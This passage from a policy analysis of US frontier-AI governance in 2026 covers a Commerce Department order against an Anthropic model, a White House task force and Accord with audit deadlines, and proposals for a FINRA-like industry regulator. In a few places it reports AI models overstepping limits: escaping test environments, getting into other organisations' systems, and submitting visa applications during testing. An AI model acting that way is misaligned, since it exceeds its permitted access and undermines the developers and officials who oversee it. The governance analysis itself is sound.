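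These critics are right that developers have an incentive to consult the government before releasing a model. A developer may lawfully release one without showing it to anyone in government, but if officials dislike what they find afterwards, Commerce can send a letter that forces the developer to switch off something its customers have begun to use. The testing scheme can therefore remain voluntary and still attract most sensible developers.

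"Licensing" is still an imperfect description. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company knows what to submit, what standard it must meet and how long a decision should take, and can usually challenge a refusal. In June, developers had none of this. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the order as continuing the administration's preference for governing through broad executive discretion.

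The federal arrangement has both of Wills's elements of supervision, access and discretion, at least for developers that take part. In that respect it is closer than New York's law to supervision of AI models. Bank supervisors, however, exercise their discretion under statutes that define their purpose, and banks know who their supervisor is. In June a developer might have had to satisfy the NSA, Commerce and the White House without knowing which of them would decide.

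Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the method. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Stratfor warned that limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A delay of two or three weeks is unlikely to have that effect by itself, though customers may hesitate to build on a model that could be withdrawn suddenly.

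Another critic, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that the government was not very frightened by the model and sent the letter as punishment. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of Claude, and had tried to label it a supply chain risk. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against this theory, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with it, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Outsiders can't settle the question while the letter and the evidence behind it remain secret. Even a government acting in good faith would struggle to show that it would have treated any developer the same way, because it has no published standard.

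### The task force and incident reporting

In the autumn, Trump assigned four officials to work out a longer-term approach. Their task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this began a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies' financial reporting.

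*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders responded before its first official meeting by publicly warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

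No legislator listing reportable incidents would have thought to include visa applications. The event would probably not count as a critical safety incident under New York's narrow definition, but officials with discretion could still respond to it. However, unlike New York's law and the EU's Code of Practice, the warning set no deadline for notification, so a developer could not tell when a notification became "delayed".

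Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would cover much more than New York's law does, and would be particularly useful for cyber security because one developer's jailbreak may work on another's model. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including risks to cyber security and critical infrastructure. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cited.

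### The White House Accord

By then the companies had made promises of their own in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later statements name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but neither signed.

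The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Under it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber security, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
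- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

The wording about unintended hacking followed a summer in which models escaped from test environments at several of these companies. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. The Accord covers deployment and also training, which the EU's AI Act may exempt.

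The board committee could be the most valuable part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staff are harder to ignore when they can take a warning straight to independent directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* makes the same point about internal auditors, who report directly to the board to stay independent of the managers they check. The directors still have to be willing to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model.

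Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

### The deadlines announced in December

The Accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed on some. The White House published the timetable, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

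| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee to check compliance | January 2027 |

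The wording of the last item is weaker than the others. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having the standards in place but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

The order of the dates is also a little awkward, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired this early could help identify gaps, but would then be judging standards it had helped to write. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan pointed out, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit.

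Each company sets its own standards, and the government has not published a common minimum. One company might require staff to watch every test of a model's hacking ability, while another might require only a weekly look at the logs. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls were working.

### Who chooses the auditors, and who hears from them

The companies hire the auditors, and presumably pay them. The published commitments do not specify whether managers or the board committee choose the auditors, what qualifications an auditor needs, or whether the government can reject one. The auditors report to the board committee. No public term requires a company to send the findings to the government or publish them, so officials may learn that an audit took place without learning its result.

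Companies often choose and pay their own auditors. Listed companies do so for audits of their financial statements, but American law places safeguards on that relationship. Many date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and other large businesses. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other work than for the audit. The Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee audit firms, as Cunningham (2025) testified to Congress.

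| | Auditor of a listed US company | AI auditor under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the appointment | The board's audit committee | Not public |
| Who pays | The company; the committee oversees the fee | Presumably the company |
| What standards apply | Common auditing standards | The company's own internal standards |
| Who inspects the auditor | The Oversight Board | Nobody named |
| Who sees the result | Investors and the public | The board committee |

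The professional services firm EY says an audit committee's duties include overseeing the auditor's engagement, qualifications, independence, pay and performance. A company could give its new AI committee the same duties without changing the Accord. That would prevent managers who want to release a model from deciding whether to renew the contract of an auditor who objected to the release.

Competition among auditors for clients would remain a problem. An auditor that works for all six signatories could lose a sixth of its clients by offending one. Large accounting firms have thousands of clients, so losing one usually matters less to them, but Arthur Andersen also had thousands and still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

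Auditors' access matters as much as who pays them. The paper *Frontier AI auditing* found that most outside assessments of AI developers rely heavily on public information or on limited access that the developer controls. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, including its information security, because a careful test of one model would not reveal that too many employees could copy the weights. The Accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls are working. This could involve that kind of audit if the company opened its records, but nothing published requires it to do so.

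There is an argument for keeping audit requirements loose at first. Cunningham criticised Sarbanes-Oxley as a one-size-fits-all law that Congress passed in a panic, replacing a decade of more measured reforms. Nobody yet has much experience of auditing an AI developer's controls, and a detailed standard written in 2026 might have required the wrong tests. A year or two of varied audits could show which methods find real problems, but the lessons will spread slowly if only each company's board sees the results.

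### What happens if a company breaks its promises

The Accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The government also has not published a procedure for deciding whether a company has complied. If one of the six companies hired its own former consultant as auditor and declared itself compliant, no official would have a clear legal basis for objecting.

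Companies might face some consequences under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies for deceiving consumers by breaking public promises about privacy and security. It could try the same with a company that falsely said it had an independent auditor. Investors could sue a listed company that misled them about an audit. New York's Attorney General could fine a large developer for breaking Accord promises that it had written into its safety framework. Illinois law will require independent audits from the start of 2027, whatever happens to the Accord.

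The government could also retaliate informally, by sending an export-control letter or cancelling federal contracts. This threat may well be more effective than a $1 million fine, but such penalties are hard to match to the offence. A company might lose its best product for missing a deadline, or avoid any penalty because the White House favours it.

### Speed, expertise and the lack of an appeal

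The federal government has acted faster than any other authority. The Commerce Department intervened three days after Fable 5's launch and reversed itself within three weeks. The EU's AI Office has much clearer legal powers, but it sent its formal questions about the Hugging Face breach roughly three months after OpenAI disclosed it. That is a very long delay when a model can find new flaws in a day.

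The US government also has knowledge that other supervisors lack. The NSA knows which methods foreign intelligence services use and employs people who attack and defend networks, so it could judge whether a model's best exploit would be new to a hostile government or years behind what that government already has. At the December meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Few organisations outside the intelligence agencies could make that judgement with confidence. However, outsiders have to take both the assessment and the secret benchmark largely on trust, and an agency may miss its own mistakes if nobody else can examine its tests.

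A developer that thinks the government has made a mistake has few ways to contest it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty to consult before making rules and from much of the usual court review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It can also ask an under secretary at Commerce to reconsider, but this is of limited use when the secretary signed the letter. Congress could create a faster appeal for decisions about AI models without exposing secrets, since judges with security clearance already review some surveillance requests in private.

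Another weakness is that the next president could quickly revoke Trump's June order. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. PPC Land observed that the June order closely resembles the one he revoked, although taking part is now voluntary. If the June order were revoked, the NSA and CISA would keep their staff and whatever they had learned, but developers, who have already seen CAISI go through three names in three years, would have to find out again whom to call and what to send.

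A statute would last longer and could specify who decides, by what standard and with what right of appeal. Bills before Congress would create a supervisor by statute, and a separate plan would give much of the supervision to an industry-funded regulator. For now, a developer preparing a release for 2027 has to ask officials whether its model crosses a threshold that the developer may never see. Even if the answer is favourable, the Commerce Department could still send the developer a letter after the launch.

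## Proposals for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit company that regulates American stockbrokers. In 2026 several heads of AI companies and, reportedly, the US Treasury Secretary supported a similar body for frontier developers. The industry would fund it and help write its rules, while a federal agency would approve the rules and hear appeals. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a slightly misleading name because members must obey its rules and the government can overrule it.

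### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for the American public. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counts more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise staff, keep records and prevent fraud. A major rule change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

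FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. A firm that breaks the rules may have to pay a fine, compensate customers or suspend its business, and FINRA can bar the worst offenders permanently. A firm that disputes a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

A second model is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards, including cybersecurity standards, for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Its supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem. However, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the commission cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. In the same situation, the SEC, which supervises FINRA, could write the missing rule itself.

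### How the idea reached the White House

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. He argues that a developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. He cites Anthropic, which had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were pressing ahead, and OpenAI, which had cut its testing time. Rivals that agreed to slow down might break antitrust law. But if Congress required every frontier developer to join one SRO and follow the same rules, none would lose business to a less careful rival.

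Thomas suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that included every major developer except xAI. The Forum already coordinated some work on risk, but its members had joined voluntarily and no government agency supervised it.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea in June and named the proposed body a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Professional auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. Once the FARO had common standards, auditors would check compliance with those instead. A company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality would protect security secrets but keep the findings from the public. Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach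 to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers give a new standards body access to their models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every three months, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. He wanted it operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

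Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, said that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both AI companies, which disliked the improvised restrictions of June, and Wall Street firms worried about hacking. Both industries would help set the standards, so banks would gain some influence over the models that attackers might use against them. It was still unclear how the regulator would test models, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

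The idea had unusually broad support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

By early December, neither Congress nor the administration had created the regulator, but the companies were planning a body of their own. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body was modelled on FINRA. Without a statute, though, membership would be voluntary, and a developer that disliked its test results could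 leave.

An existing SRO, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, also filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC on 1 December. They would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year and to report publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But companies choose where to list their shares, so a developer could avoid an exchange with demanding rules.

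### Who would join, and who would supervise

Thomas published the most detailed design at the end of July. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. Unlike New York's law, the design has no revenue test, because Thomas wants start-ups that build such models to have a say in the rules.

He accepts that computation is a poor measure of ability and wants to replace it with a test of capabilities. The supervising agency would make that change, because existing members might otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The agency could also designate a company that had clearly arranged its business to avoid the threshold.

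Thomas sees drawbacks in every candidate for supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee SROs but cannot evaluate a model's hacking ability. He thinks the Energy Department has no regulatory culture, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and Commerce is too friendly to industry. A new agency could take years to set up. He chooses an expanded version of CAISI, the federal model-testing body, which would stay in the Commerce Department but become separate from its parent institute.

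CAISI would need to grow a great deal. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts its budget at $15 million. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for about fifteen. He expects the SRO to do most of the technical work, but CAISI would still need enough experts to judge the quality of that work.

### The board and its rules

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas likewise wants independent governors on an AI regulator's board to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors. In April he proposed giving every member company a seat, but he now thinks this would make the board too large and would accept it only as a temporary compromise.

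A new independent governor would need majority votes from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Either group could block a candidate it considered biased, but a stubborn group could also leave seats empty. The supervisor could also veto a candidate. Governors would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants this protection because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

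The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from developers. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee that reports directly to the board. The officers might need a licence from the SRO to approve safety tests. An officer who approved a careless test could then lose their licence as well as their job, which would give officers a good reason to resist pressure from managers.

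An industry that writes its own rules may stop after the first set. If models kept escaping from their test environments and the SRO had no rule on isolating them, the supervisor could demand a draft by a statutory deadline. It could impose its own rule if the SRO missed the deadline or submitted an inadequate draft. Companies usually prefer rules they have drafted themselves, so this threat might be enough to make the SRO act. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over, Thomas would confine it to listed subjects, require it to consult the public and give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

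### How a disputed test would reach a federal court

A developer could deploy a model only after it passed the SRO's safety tests, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. Suppose the rules barred deployment of any model that could take over a standard test network with its safeguards on. An examiner reports that a new model took over the network in 2 of 20 attempts. The developer objects that a configuration mistake gave the model extra access, as happened in AISI's Zero Energy test.

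Thomas separates the jobs of examiner and test designer, so the examiner would have less reason to defend the test. The two sides would first try to settle, perhaps by repeating the test on a corrected network or agreeing on stronger filters against hacking requests. Thomas expects most disputes to end there. If this one did not, the SRO would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

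The developer could win in court and still lose business to competitors, because its model would presumably stay off the market during the appeals. Thomas sets no time limits for the appeals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommends that Congress set deadlines for the agency's review, send cases to a designated federal court and decide whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards in the meantime. Some board members would also come from the developer's competitors, so a statute would need to make them recuse themselves.

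If the developer released the model anyway, the supervisor would probably take over. Under Thomas's July design, the SRO would handle examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would concentrate on violations that warranted a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use. Both bodies would still have the power to enforce, so the supervisor could act if the SRO was reluctant to punish a powerful member. In his April article, Thomas had proposed a stronger SRO that could itself impose fines and suspend models.

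### A levy on computing power

Thomas would not collect the SRO's money directly from its members. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, and the statute would set minimum and maximum rates:

levy = rate × spending on computing power

If customers spent $200 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million. Almost everyone who used AI in America would contribute a little, including users of foreign models running in American data centres. No single developer could then threaten the SRO by withholding its fees.

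Under the levy, the SRO would be less financially independent of its members than Thomas suggests, because some developers also sell computing power. Google, for example, would pay part of the levy as a cloud company while the SRO examined its Gemini models. Still, Google could not legally refuse to pay, and the SRO could not raise more money by pleasing it.

### Foreign and open models

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or test the hacking ability of an American model, and that foreigners could not get the security clearances the work requires. For a foreign model that runs on its developer's servers, the law would therefore target the American companies that provide access to it, which could offer only a version the SRO had certified.

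Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need another approach because their developers may have no interest in complying. The supervisor would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those it approved. An American company could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. If a model failed the test, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test.

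This could work reasonably well for a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Thomas concedes that a determined individual would still get hold of a foreign model. The attackers in the NCSC's November findings used cheap open models and would probably not have checked a register first. In the long run, Thomas and Google both want countries to recognise one another's tests. This would spare developers duplicate testing, but it would not stop people from downloading a model that had failed every country's tests.

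### Voluntary testing or compulsory certification

Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. His threshold would depend on benchmark results from the start, so it would cover a small company with a very capable model.

A voluntary scheme could start without waiting for Congress, and testers could correct bad tests before a failure could block a product launch. But Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. While it remained voluntary, a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part.

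Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for compulsory testing in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

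Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. It would cover a developer that met both of these conditions:

- It builds models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which New York's revenue test misses. Anthropic would also require developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt, but would give them 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

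The framework is more cautious about blocking a model than the essay is. It offers several options, one of which would let an agency act only by suing. Another would let the agency step in only for a listed failure, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of a model's danger. These limits would protect developers from political favouritism, but officials could not act if they spotted a danger that the evaluator had missed.

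According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single system led by the United States. Amodei and Hassabis disagree more about who should have the final say. Amodei would give it to the government, while Hassabis would have an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, set the test that a model must pass.

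### Competing private regulators

Other proposals would let developers choose their regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking a model. Amodei's essay mentions this approach as one way to organise testing.

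*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make joining optional. The government would authorise several private bodies with different standards and methods. A developer certified by one of them would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks that nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, and that it therefore makes sense to try several at once.

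Protection from lawsuits may be too small a reward to attract developers in the case of hacking, since victims can seldom trace an attack to a particular model and sue.

Competition could also lower standards, because developers have an incentive to choose the least demanding regulator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Thomas objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check a private auditor's results, duplicating the auditor's work. He would let one SRO run the audits.

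A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses part of this approach. CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and developers would need a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 813 would create similar organisations, but developers would not have to use them.

| | Must developers take part? | Who tests? | What if a model fails? |
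|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Yes | The SRO | The developer cannot deploy it |
| Hassabis | Not at first | The standards body and federal experts | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
| Anthropic | Yes | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Fines, a ban on new releases or limits on use |
| Ball | No | A private body the developer chooses | No protection from lawsuits over misuse |

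### Capture by the largest developers

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. The risk is obvious when those companies pay for the regulator and sit on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare such funding to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

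Thomas relies mainly on the independent majority to prevent capture, but FINRA may soon lose its own majority of public governors. In November, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of the seats. That would remove a safeguard dating from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. Congress could guard against a similar change at an AI SRO by writing the independent majority into the statute, so that the SRO and a friendly supervisor could not remove it by themselves.

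Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority of independent members is enough, because those members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would divide the work. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, while developers would fund shared testing equipment and software, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This arrangement would be harder to capture than Thomas's single body, but slower to set up and harder to coordinate.

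Large developers could also write rules that keep out newcomers. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI than in stockbroking, because a company that spends billions on computing can afford to comply. He is probably right about cost, but rules can favour incumbents in other ways. For instance, developers that keep their weights secret could persuade the SRO that publishing weights is unsafe. Thomas partly avoids this by having the supervisor write the rules for open-weight models, and Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board.

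### FINRA's own record

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of putting brokers before investors, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". It labelled none in the first year it had this power, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted no firms.

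The SRO has had larger failures too. In 1994 researchers found signs that dealers on the Nasdaq market were keeping their profit margins artificially wide, and the SEC later required more public representation on the SRO's board. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years from inside a brokerage that the SRO was supposed to examine.

Thomas replies that reforms such as FINRA's whistleblower office followed these scandals, and that a new SRO could adopt them from the start. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with other arrangements and concluded that their advantages outweigh the risk of capture, though the SEC was partly judging a system it runs. His better argument is that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an AI SRO would have perhaps a dozen members, and examiners could get to know each of them well.

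Having so few members would not solve the problem Bennett described. Large developers can afford almost any fine, so the SRO would depend on its power to hold back a model. Using that power against a company with billions of dollars at stake would take more courage than fining a stockbroker. Drawing on the history of finance, Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026) that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

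### Whether the Constitution allows it

Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without overseeing its use. Courts have let private bodies help regulate as long as public officials keep the final authority. Thomas would therefore require the supervisor to approve every rule and allow it to enforce the rules itself.

A recent case suggests that this may not be enough for the most severe penalties. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, as the Cato Institute explains. Expulsion can put a broker out of business, and blocking a frontier model could cost a developer far more. An AI SRO might therefore need the supervisor's agreement before blocking a model.

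Cato argues that fixing the legal problem would undermine the reason for having an SRO, because each additional approval and appeal makes a private regulator slower and more like a government agency. The SEC's private regulators also came under more government control over time. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges governed themselves. By 1975 self-regulation had left enough gaps that Congress gave the SEC much closer control.

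Cato instead proposes several smaller private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might supervise one for hacking, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biology. CAISI would set minimum standards for the private bodies, which would test models and recommend fixes. Only a government agency could block a release. CISA knows far more about hacking than the SEC does, but a general-purpose model would need approval from several bodies, and a danger that none of them covered might go untested.

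The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, has a more radical objection. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA is itself unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise real executive power to be properly appointed officers, usually chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It says FINRA's examiners and rule-writers exercise such power without being appointed this way. The foundation made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

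This is a litigant's argument, and FINRA still operates, but it poses a problem for Thomas's proposal. Thomas likes the SRO's board because the president cannot dismiss its members, which is what Morgan objects to. Supervisory approval of the rules would not resolve Morgan's objection because, in his view, the examiners and governors would still lack a proper appointment. If the courts agreed with Morgan, Congress could make the governors federal officers, but the board would then lose much of its independence from the president.

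### Whether the supervisor would understand the tests

The Bessent plan would have the SEC supervise the SRO. The SEC oversees markets and, according to Thomas, lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate models for hacking or biological threats. It could still check that the SRO had followed fair procedures, kept its accounts properly and disciplined its members. But it would struggle to judge an appeal over whether a test network was realistic, and might defer to the SRO.

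The SRO might also lack reliable ways to assess models, because the science of testing them is young. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models quickly outgrow benchmarks and that a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview support these warnings. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the SRO certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state openly that early results are provisional.

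Secrecy would also make the work harder. FINRA has never had to protect an examination report that could help a foreign government attack a power grid. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. A small group with security clearances would pass on what intelligence agencies knew about attackers, so that testers could design realistic tests without the agencies writing them.

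Thomas admits that in theory a government regulator could have all the advantages he claims for an SRO. Congress could let it pay engineers $1 million, fund it through a levy and exempt it from slow procedures. He thinks Congress would not do this for civil servants, and notes that it has repeatedly given private bodies such freedom. His argument rests on a judgement about American politics, so it applies less to countries that already pay for expert testers inside government, as Britain does at AISI.

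## Proposals for government supervisors with standing access to developers

Some proposals would have public officials monitor a developer year-round, as examiners do at large banks, and read its internal documents without waiting for an incident or a release. Developers have voluntarily offered part of this. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues. But evaluators whose access depends on the developer's invitation cannot order a change or stop a release.

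### Why Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules

Wills argues that a detailed rule may soon address the wrong problem because nobody can list the dangerous things that next year's models will do. For example, a rule requiring developers to test whether a model can exploit known flaws would not cover its ability to find new ones.

Developers also know much more about their models than regulators do. They see what a model can do before the public does, and they know how their own staff use it. An official who relies on published documents learns about a new hacking ability at about the same time as attackers do.

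Officials need to be able to ask for information that nobody thought to list in a statute. Deciding what to ask for and how to respond to unexpected answers involves discretion. Wills adds that discretion gives companies a reason to cooperate, because officials can be more lenient with developers that are open about their problems.

Discretion also gives officials a lot of power, sometimes with little accountability, so Wills would not use supervision everywhere. The longer paper behind the blog post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.

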